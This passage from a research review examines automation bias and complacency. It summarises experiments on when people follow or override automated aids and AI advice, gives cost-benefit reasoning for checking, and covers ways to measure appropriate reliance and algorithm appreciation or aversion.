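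In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft. They hear a bang, the aircraft becomes hard to handle, and they smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the two engines 18 times. From one choice to the next, Skitka varied how often the computer and the gauges were each right (50, 80 or 90 percent of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

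Skitka scored each choice 1 if the student followed the computer and -1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they split about evenly. The distance to the airport made no difference.

This scenario offered a choice between two actions. In the flight simulation, the aid always recommended acting, while the gauges often indicated that no action was needed, so a preference for acting could have looked like a preference for the computer. Skitka tested this with two more scenarios, in which one source called for action and the other indicated that all was well. In the first, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and in the second, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor.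 Half of the students in each study got the warning from the computer, and the other half got it from the gauges.

The averages were again close to zero (-0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor), but students favoured whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and -0.38 when the gauges did, so students shut the reactor down in a little over two thirds of cases, whichever source gave the warning. They were more inclined to shut it down if overheating could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they preferred to stop only when they were in a safe neighbourhood.

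Skitka calls this an action bias, because students sometimes followed the less reliable source. It may instead have been sensible caution. If one source is right 80 percent of the time and another 90 percent, following the first can still be the better choice when ignoring it risks a radioactive release and following it means losing some hours of electricity. Either way, a preference for action may have contributed when pilots in the earlier experiments shut down an engine after a false warning, but it cannot explain omission errors, in which people did nothing.

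Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other information. Her flight simulation supports this, because any student who noticed a conflict between the gauges and the automated aid knew the gauges were right.

The scenarios themselves are weaker evidence. The students learned from them that the two sources disagreed, and Skitka checked that everyone had understood this before the choices began. The students therefore didn't need to look for the disagreement and couldn't miss it by looking carelessly, so the studies cannot distinguish a person who never looks from one who looks and takes nothing in. Real operators also rarely know exactly how reliable each source is. Only the percentages and the level of risk changed between questions, so comparing the percentages was an obvious strategy. The students also had no other task, and no real engine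 was at risk.

A group with no average preference between the gauges and the computer can still include people who discount the gauges. In the aircraft scenario, students' individual scores clustered around -0.33 and 0.33, so some leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

### Looking without taking in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to diagnose its faults. An automated aid suggested diagnoses to 42 of them, and the other 14 had no aid. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. The experimenters had worked out beforehand which readings a person needed to confirm or rule out each diagnosis, so the click log showed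 whether someone had opened all of them.

The experimenters told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 participants with the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 without it identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to recognise.

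Eleven of the 18 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They differed from those who caught the mistake mainly in how long they looked. Those who caught it spent more time on each reading than they had while the aid was right, whereas those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Someone who notices and weighs conflicting evidence would probably slow down, so Manzey and colleagues suspected that these participants had not noticed the conflict.

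In a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, they stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the participant had looked at and what those readings had shown. Fewer people accepted the wrong diagnosis this time, but again some of them had opened everything they needed:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
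|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the wrong diagnosis** | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| **Had not opened all the necessary readings** | 7 | 6 |
| **Had opened all the necessary readings** | 11 | 5 |
| **Had opened them but could not correctly report what they showed** | Not asked | 4 |
| **Had opened them and knew that they contradicted the aid** | Not asked | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the readings correctly said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The one participant who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Among the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

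Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They cite a similar finding by Sarter and colleagues (2007) that pilots made errors about the flight computer's mode even after looking at the display that showed it.

The questions tested memory, so they cannot prove what participants noticed at the time. A person who has just accepted a diagnosis may remember a reading that fits it, as the pilots in the 1998 cockpit study remembered cues that had not been there. The unchanged pace in the first experiment is better evidence in this respect because it does not depend on memory. The breakdown of causes in the second experiment is based on only 11 people. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had usually not checked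 it properly, so the share who look at the information without taking it in may vary widely.

Skitka's doubts about discounting are fairly well supported, since Manzey and colleagues found only one clear case of it. But her alternative explanation, that people don't look, accounts for only about half of the errors in these two experiments. Someone investigating an error therefore can't assume that an operator checked the computer's advice just because a log shows that the operator opened every relevant display.

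### The effort of checking

In the life-support simulation, the easiest diagnoses to check required two readings, while the hardest also required participants to change something in the system and watch the effect. Participants with an aid completed 97.6 percent of the necessary checks for the easiest diagnoses and 91.1 percent for the hardest. The drop was largest among those whose aid also offered to carry out the repair and control the system in the meantime. They usually opened the readings but tended to skip the hands-on step.

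As the session went on, participants also opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5 percent of the essential ones. Their diagnoses did not get worse, which suggests that a person who learns which checks matter can reasonably skip the rest.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of effort with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from the table. The worker had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the workers also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, so for them rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it.

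Workers who had to enter the right figure objected less often. They let more wrong figures stand, as one would expect if people avoid effort, but they also rejected fewer figures that were right. They judged 68 percent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 percent for the others, and this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. So the extra work did not make people less accurate, but it seems to have made them want to be surer before they objected.

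The harm from making objections more laborious depends on how often the AI system is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the seven figures were wrong. If only one figure in 100 were wrong, people would have far more opportunities to reject a correct figure than to miss a wrong one, and making objections more laborious could improve overall accuracy. More of the AI system's errors would still get through, and if they were serious, they could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

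The experiment also tested the effects of a bonus and of early errors by the AI system. Half of the workers could win 75 pence for being among the most accurate 10 percent, but they did no better than the rest. The AI system's first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the others, but this had no clear effect on how workers judged the remaining seven. However, the researchers did not tell workers whether their answers were correct, so some of those who saw three wrong figures may not have realised the figures were wrong.

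The workers' attitudes mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but did better overall. Suspicion was a good strategy when most of the figures were wrong, but it might not be with a more accurate system.

Some errors were hard to catch even with effort. Workers caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The rules were on the screen but difficult to apply, and a bonus cannot help people who don't know how to judge an answer. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results do not show how many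 of these errors the suggestions caused.

### Sharing responsibility with a machine

People may check less because they feel that the machine has taken over part of the job. After the first flight simulation, Skitka asked the students who had an aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors. Among the 39 students in the analysis, the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

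These correlations are fairly strong, but the students answered after the flight. Someone who had followed the aid throughout could truthfully say that it had taken over responsibility, even if that feeling had not caused them to follow it. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.59. Some may have relied on the aid because they thought it worked, without feeling less responsible for the result.

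Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in teams, called social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task than they would alone. It is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what. Research discussed in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* suggests that people are more likely to loaf when their partner works well, and that a poor partner can even make them try harder. If people treat machines the same way, a highly reliable machine should encourage loafing.

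Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for this effect with a robot. Their 42 participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks where it had found defects. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a participant uncovered. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task but missed five in the last quarter.

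People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and said they had put in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. Manzey and colleagues found something similar in the life-support simulation. In both studies, a record of where people looked would have made their checking seem better than it was.

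The experiment does not show that shared responsibility was the cause. By the last quarter of the task, people working alone had already had to look for 72 defects themselves, while those with the robot had seen 72 defects, all marked in red. Those with the robot may have missed more because they had less practice in spotting unmarked defects or had learned not to expect them. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. The study found no difference in performance, although those with a robot tended to report the least effort.

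Adding a second person does not necessarily help. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as those who flew alone. Each member of a pair may have relied on the other as well as on the aid. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so some may have been too busy to notice the aid's mistakes.

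### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey combined many of these influences into a single model of complacency and automation bias. They argued that both are largely problems of attention, and described how such problems develop:

1. A person acquires a tendency to be less attentive with a particular system. They call this tendency complacency potential. It depends on the system, for example on how reliable it is and whether its reliability varies, and on the person, including their attitude to technology and confidence in their own abilities.
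2. Circumstances influence whether the person's attention actually drops. Competing tasks, a heavy workload or tiredness make this more likely.
3. The person then skips some of the available information, or looks at it without processing it properly, and so has a poorer understanding of what is happening.
4. While the system is right, this has no visible consequences. When it fails, the person may make an omission or commission error.
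5. The outcome changes the person's future behaviour. When nothing goes wrong, the person learns that less checking is enough, which Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". When the person notices a failure, they become more attentive again.

The model explains why people with several tasks monitored a system poorly when its reliability was constant and better when it varied. It covers both people who don't look at the relevant information and people who look but don't take it in. It does less to explain the participant who knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, or the students in Skitka's research who preferred whichever source called for action, because these people had the relevant information in mind.

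The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested the last step. The aid gave half of the 88 participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 people who had experienced the early mistake accepted the final one, compared with nine of the other 44. Among those who worked with the aid for longer, people who had experienced the early mistake opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly as it gave correct diagnoses, but they did not start checking less.

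The experiment showed little sign of learned carelessness. Half of the participants saw five correct diagnoses in a row before the final mistake, and the other half saw 20. If success made people careless, more of the second group should have accepted the wrong diagnosis, but five did, compared with six in the first group. People for whom the aid kept working came to trust it more, but they did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, while operators at work may use the same system for years, so carelessness might develop too slowly for this experiment to detect.

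## When is relying on an imperfect computer a mistake?

Experimenters record an error whenever someone follows a computer's wrong answer that they could have checked. Skipping the check may still have been reasonable, because checking takes time and attention that the person could use elsewhere. Whether it was reasonable depends on what the check was worth before anyone knew the outcome.

### What a check is worth

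Suppose a computer is wrong with probability p. A check catches an error, if there is one, with probability d, and catching it avoids a loss L. The check costs c in time, effort or delay. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, because some errors get past the check, plus the cost c. Checking therefore pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an office worker approves payments prepared by software. A wrong payment costs $1,000, the worker catches 80 percent of wrong payments by checking, and each check costs $5 of working time.

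| The software is right | Expected saving from one check | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the time | $80 | Yes |
| 99 percent of the time | $8 | Yes |
| 99.9 percent of the time | $0.80 | No |

Checking saves money only if more than one payment in 160 is wrong. A worker who stops checking once the software gets only one payment in 1,000 wrong will miss the next error, but has made a sensible decision. If a wrong payment cost $1 million, checking would save money until errors fell to one in 160,000.

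People seem to take the stakes into account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, describes evidence that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when a good answer matters to them. For example, they take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet.

The chance of catching an error matters as much as the chance that there is one. Beck and colleagues' online workers caught 82 percent of mistyped digits but only 31 percent of errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. With the office worker's costs and one error in 100, a check is worth making at the first rate, because it saves $8.20 on average, but at the second it saves only $3.10, which is too little to justify it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that a person who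 cannot tell the computer's wrong answers from its right ones should always follow whichever is right more often, the computer or their own judgment.

The formula leaves out the harm that checking can do. If the office worker blocks one good payment in 20, and each of these mistakes costs $100, checking costs about $5 more per payment. At 99 percent reliability, checking then costs more than it saves.

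The pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning do badly by this standard. Checking the other fire indicators took little time, and the pilots lost the use of an engine by not acting on them. Their decision would be easier to defend if a few seconds' delay in a real fire were very dangerous.

### Rare failures

An operator may apply the rule correctly and still check too little, because experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose the payment software makes a $100 mistake once in 100 payments and a $1 million mistake once in 10,000. Over 10,000 payments, the small mistakes cost about $10,000 and the large one costs $1 million, which is 99 percent of the total loss.

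After 1,000 payments, the worker has probably seen about ten small mistakes, and there is a 90 percent chance that they have never seen the large one. If they count only the small mistakes, a check saves 80 cents on average, which is less than its $5 cost. If they include the large mistake, it saves about $81. What Parasuraman and Manzey call learned carelessness can therefore be a reasonable response to too little experience.

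A manufacturer that collects failure reports from hundreds of sites can better estimate the risk than one operator can. The operator may also disagree with everyone else about whether checking is worth the effort, since the operator does the checking while passengers or patients may suffer most of the harm if the computer is wrong.

### The NASA study as a cost calculation

Skitka's flight simulation, in which an aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, shows how much the cost of a failure matters. The aid helped students on those 88 events and hurt them on the other 12, when it missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Subtracting the average scores on the 88 events from the totals gives the averages for the 12:

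| | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **88 events the aid handled correctly** | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| **12 events on which it failed** | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| **All 100 events** | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid did more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 events was more than about 1.8 times (11.18 / 6.19) as bad as a mistake on an ordinary event. That could easily be true in a real aircraft, for example if the aid were good at routine reminders but missed fires.

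The score of 11.83 out of 12 probably overstates how well the unaided students did. The scoring was lenient on the six unannounced events, and judging by the totals, unaided students received full marks on the six events with wrong instructions, though they never saw those instructions. If they had been right only as often as on ordinary events (82 percent), the aid would have reduced correct responses on the 12 events by about 4.2, and the threshold would be about 2.7.

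The threshold also depends on how often the aid fails. If it failed on only one event in 100, with the same average gain and loss per event, a mistake made when the aid failed would have to be about 24 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake to cancel the benefit. People would probably catch fewer failures of such a reliable aid, but even if they caught none, the threshold would be about 13.

### When does a missed failure show complacency?

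In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove that someone monitored too little. To show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often an ideal monitor would look at the display, then show that the person looked less often. They objected that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. They thought that poor system design might be at fault.

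An operator may have so many instruments that the best possible schedule allows only one glance at each every 30 seconds. Even if the operator follows that schedule perfectly, a fault that shows for only ten seconds will fall between glances and be missed about two times in three.

In the 1993 flight experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught far more failures when the computer's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. Both groups had the same three tasks, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the failures people missed. For some participants in the constant group, the computer missed many malfunctions, so more checking should have been worthwhile. However, the experiment did not establish how much checking would have been best.

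*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to establish this for a similar flight simulation. It assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculated which had the lowest penalty. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

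In this model, the best way to monitor was the same no matter how reliable the automation was. That is hard to reconcile with the checking rule, in which a check is worth less when errors are rarer. The result must depend partly on the penalties set in the model for each look and each missed failure, so the model offers one possible standard of good monitoring but doesn't establish which standard is right.

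### Is complacency only a label?

Some critics reject the concept itself. Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002), followed by Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that several popular terms in safety research are "folk models", which sound like explanations but have little scientific content. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an article on an aviation safety website, sets out three charges against such terms:

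- They replace one broad term with another. An investigator who writes "complacency" instead of "human error" has not explained anything.
- They are hard to prove wrong, because nobody has broken them down into behaviour that an observer could look for.
- They spread too easily. When a term has no firm definition, people can find examples of it everywhere.

The literature defines complacency in many ways, including as overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a "low index of suspicion". Accident investigators also use the word often. Aerossurance reports that, in a review of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified 75 percent under "complacency and over familiarity".

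One near miss in that review happened near Doncaster in 2015. Earlier that day, the team had walked back from their work site while trains were running, and nothing had happened. After lunch they assumed they could do it again. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor, but the earlier safe walk explains much more. It also suggests a remedy, such as teaching track workers that one safe trip is little evidence that the next will be safe.

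Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can define the concepts by how they measure them.

Later life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues also answer much of the criticism as it applies to complacency. They measured incomplete checking directly, and their results could have confirmed learned carelessness but showed little sign of it. However, the experimenters' list of necessary readings shows only which checks could expose a mistake, and a person might reasonably decide that some were not worth the effort.

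A definition that works in an experiment does not explain why people check less. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the circumstances in which complacency occurs as well understood but strong psychological theory as missing, and offers a computer model to help fill the gap.

The critics' case is stronger for accident investigations than for experiments. An investigator rarely knows how often an operator looked at each display, let alone how often they should have, and may be tempted to infer carelessness from the accident itself. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, have since broadened their criticism to the treatment of people as components of a work system. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a paper by Dekker, accepts that objection but keeps the concept of situation awareness, arguing that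 the whole system of people and equipment holds this awareness and can lose it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice can avoid some of this dispute by scoring decisions rather than attention. Schemmer and colleagues propose a method in which a person answers a question, sees the AI system's advice and answers again. The method counts only cases where the first answer differs from the advice, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI system, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out.

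The method produces two scores:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose a doctor checks 100 X-rays for fractures and disagrees with an AI system on 40 of them. The system is right in 30 of those cases and the doctor in the other ten. After seeing the system's advice, the doctor switches to the right answer in 18 of the 30 cases, which gives an AI reliance score of 60 percent, and keeps the right answer in six of the ten, which gives a self-reliance score of 60 percent. A doctor who always followed the system would score 100 percent for AI reliance and zero for self-reliance, and one who always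 ignored it would score the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues used the method in an experiment with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI system was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it judged half of them correctly. Participants scored 29.59 percent for AI reliance and 71.87 percent for self-reliance. The researchers took the self-reliance score as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

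The two scores together suggest otherwise. Participants adopted the advice in about 30 percent of the cases where it would have corrected them and 28 percent of those where it misled them, so they hardly distinguished between the two. They mostly stuck to their first answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies similar scores to advice from language models, makes this easy to see by dividing the first rate by the second. A ratio of 1 means that people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice:

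| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor in the example** | 60 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| **Hotel reviews, advice only** | 30 percent | 28 percent | 1.1 |
| **Hotel reviews, advice with key words highlighted** | 39 percent | 31 percent | 1.3 |

A single overall score can hide this difference, because when most advice is right, people can improve their score by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

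### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

The doctor in the example ended up with the right answer in 24 of the 40 disagreements. Following the AI system every time would have given 30 right answers. The doctor accepted four of the system's wrong answers, which most researchers would call over-reliance, but would have done better by relying on the system more.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI system, which for the doctor is 22 out of 40, or 55 percent. They compare this with the level an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose.

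If the X-rays contain enough information to settle every disagreement, an ideal decision-maker would follow the system in 30 cases and get all 40 right. If it could follow the system only 22 times, it would choose 22 of those 30 cases and get 32 right. So eight of the doctor's 16 wrong answers come from following the system too rarely, and the other eight come from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs rather than by counting wrong answers, so a missed fracture can count for more than a false alarm.

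They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI system. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, so a general warning to trust it less would have done little good. The ideal is an upper limit calculated from the experiment's own data, and real people could not be expected to reach it.

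A more modest test is whether a person and a computer together do better than either alone. In Skitka's study, a student who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right. Students with the aid averaged 88.67. On average, they responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but got 4.97 of the other 88 wrong even though the aid was right. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise a similar pattern across many experiments with AI. On average, people with AI do better than people alone, but often worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone.

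Researchers have not agreed on one measure of reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and ten used an older one based only on whether the final decision follows right or wrong advice. If a person and an AI system both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, while the newer one excludes it.

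In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. The newer scores require this initial answer, but asking for it is also a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the question first. People who see a computer's answer straight away, as they do with most software, may follow wrong advice more often than the people in these experiments did.

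## Do people give a computer's advice more weight than a person's?

People may follow a computer's wrong answer because it comes from a computer, or because they were given an answer, whatever its source. Experiments that compare people with and without an aid cannot separate these explanations, because the group without an aid gets no advice. To separate them, researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. Any average difference in how far the two groups follow the advice must then come from its stated source.

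Researchers call it algorithm appreciation when people give advice more weight because it comes from a computer, and algorithm aversion when they give it less weight for the same reason.

### Weight of advice

In many of these experiments, participants estimate a number, see the advice and then estimate again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a participant moves:

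weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and you change your estimate to 152. You have moved 9 of the 20 pounds, so the weight of advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if you had ignored the advice and 1 if you had adopted it completely.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people such a photograph. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment and one pound below the true weight. Because an average is both a calculation and a summary of people's guesses, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either an algorithm or other people. In two further experiments, participants predicted the chart positions of songs and how much someone would like a potential date.

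| Task | Weight of advice from "people" | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing a man's weight** | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Predicting chart positions** | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| **Predicting romantic attraction** | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Participants gave the algorithm more weight in all three tasks. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

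People can favour an algorithm's advice over a person's and still give it too little weight. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, the most accurate strategy is generally to average your estimate with theirs, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. An average of many people's estimates should get much more weight. In another experiment, participants learned that the human advice came from one person and that the algorithm had combined estimates from 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weights were about 0.5 and 1, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

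The human advisers in these experiments were anonymous and had no special knowledge, so the results don't show that people would prefer a computer to a doctor. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006) in which participants imagined being patients. The participants followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

### After the computer makes a mistake

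The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 participants acted as a business school's admissions officer. Their task was to predict how well past students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Another made 15 predictions themselves and saw how accurate they were. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

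Participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. The same thing happened when the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, where the model had an even larger advantage. Across all five studies, 83 percent of the participants who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model do better. Seeing people's mistakes, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human predictions.

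Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first study, the model's predictions of students' positions in their class were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and participants may have expected better from a model described as sophisticated. But their own predictions were off by about 27 points, and they would have earned more on average by choosing the model ($1.78) than by relying on themselves ($1.38).

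The model's predictions in this study really were different from people's, so the study did not test the effect of labels. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model's mistakes either preferred it or were indifferent, so the study also does not show that people dislike algorithms from the start, although other researchers often cite it for that. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because people may favour an algorithm they know nothing about and turn against it once they see it make mistakes.

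Older research examined expert systems, programs that apply rules based on specialists' knowledge. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), Jaap Dijkstra and two colleagues found that 84 participants considered such systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) studied how people responded when the system was wrong. According to Logg and colleagues, participants still preferred the system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

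One difference may be how clearly people see the mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true result after each practice prediction, whereas people who use real systems may learn about an error much later, or never. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

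### Cadets identifying aircraft

Two experiments published in 2026 tested how labels affect people with relevant training. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

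Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Whether the adviser was labeled an AI system or an analyst made no significant difference in either group. Members of the public changed their answers 12.1 percent of the time after advice from the AI system and 11.1 percent after advice from the analyst. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 percent. (The study's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more informative than the rates.) The adviser's testing affected cadets more than the label did. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive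 testing and training, and 4.6 percent when the testing and training were still under way.

Differences between types of advice were statistically significant in the full sample of 9,000, so the label may have an effect too small to detect in the smaller groups.

Cadets were also less likely to follow the AI system when it was wrong. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer themselves, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help. However, the cadets took part three years after the public did, and military training was not randomly assigned.

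The cadets were also better at the task from the start, answering 77 percent correctly in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. There were only two possible answers, so the public did barely better than guessing. It was reasonable for many of them to follow any adviser who seemed competent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence of strong algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, the analysis seems to include every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI system confirmed it would count as having rejected the advice.

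### Teachers correcting marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did find that labelling a mark as a person's or a computer's had an effect, but only for one kind of error. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which they believed came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. The mark was too harsh in half of the cases, where the work deserved 8, and too generous in the other half, where it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

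| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark too harsh by 3 points** | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| **Mark too generous by 3 points** | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an algorithm had given it. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the algorithm label increased the error left after correction by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. For generous marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

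The teachers did not seem to think highly of AI grading. The researchers asked how willing they were to let AI grade, and the average answer was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. So people can defer to a computer in a particular case even if they dislike the idea of using one.

The reason only harsh marks had this effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left the algorithm's harsh marks in place because harshness made it seem competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may also have been justifying their decision.

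### Why the results differ

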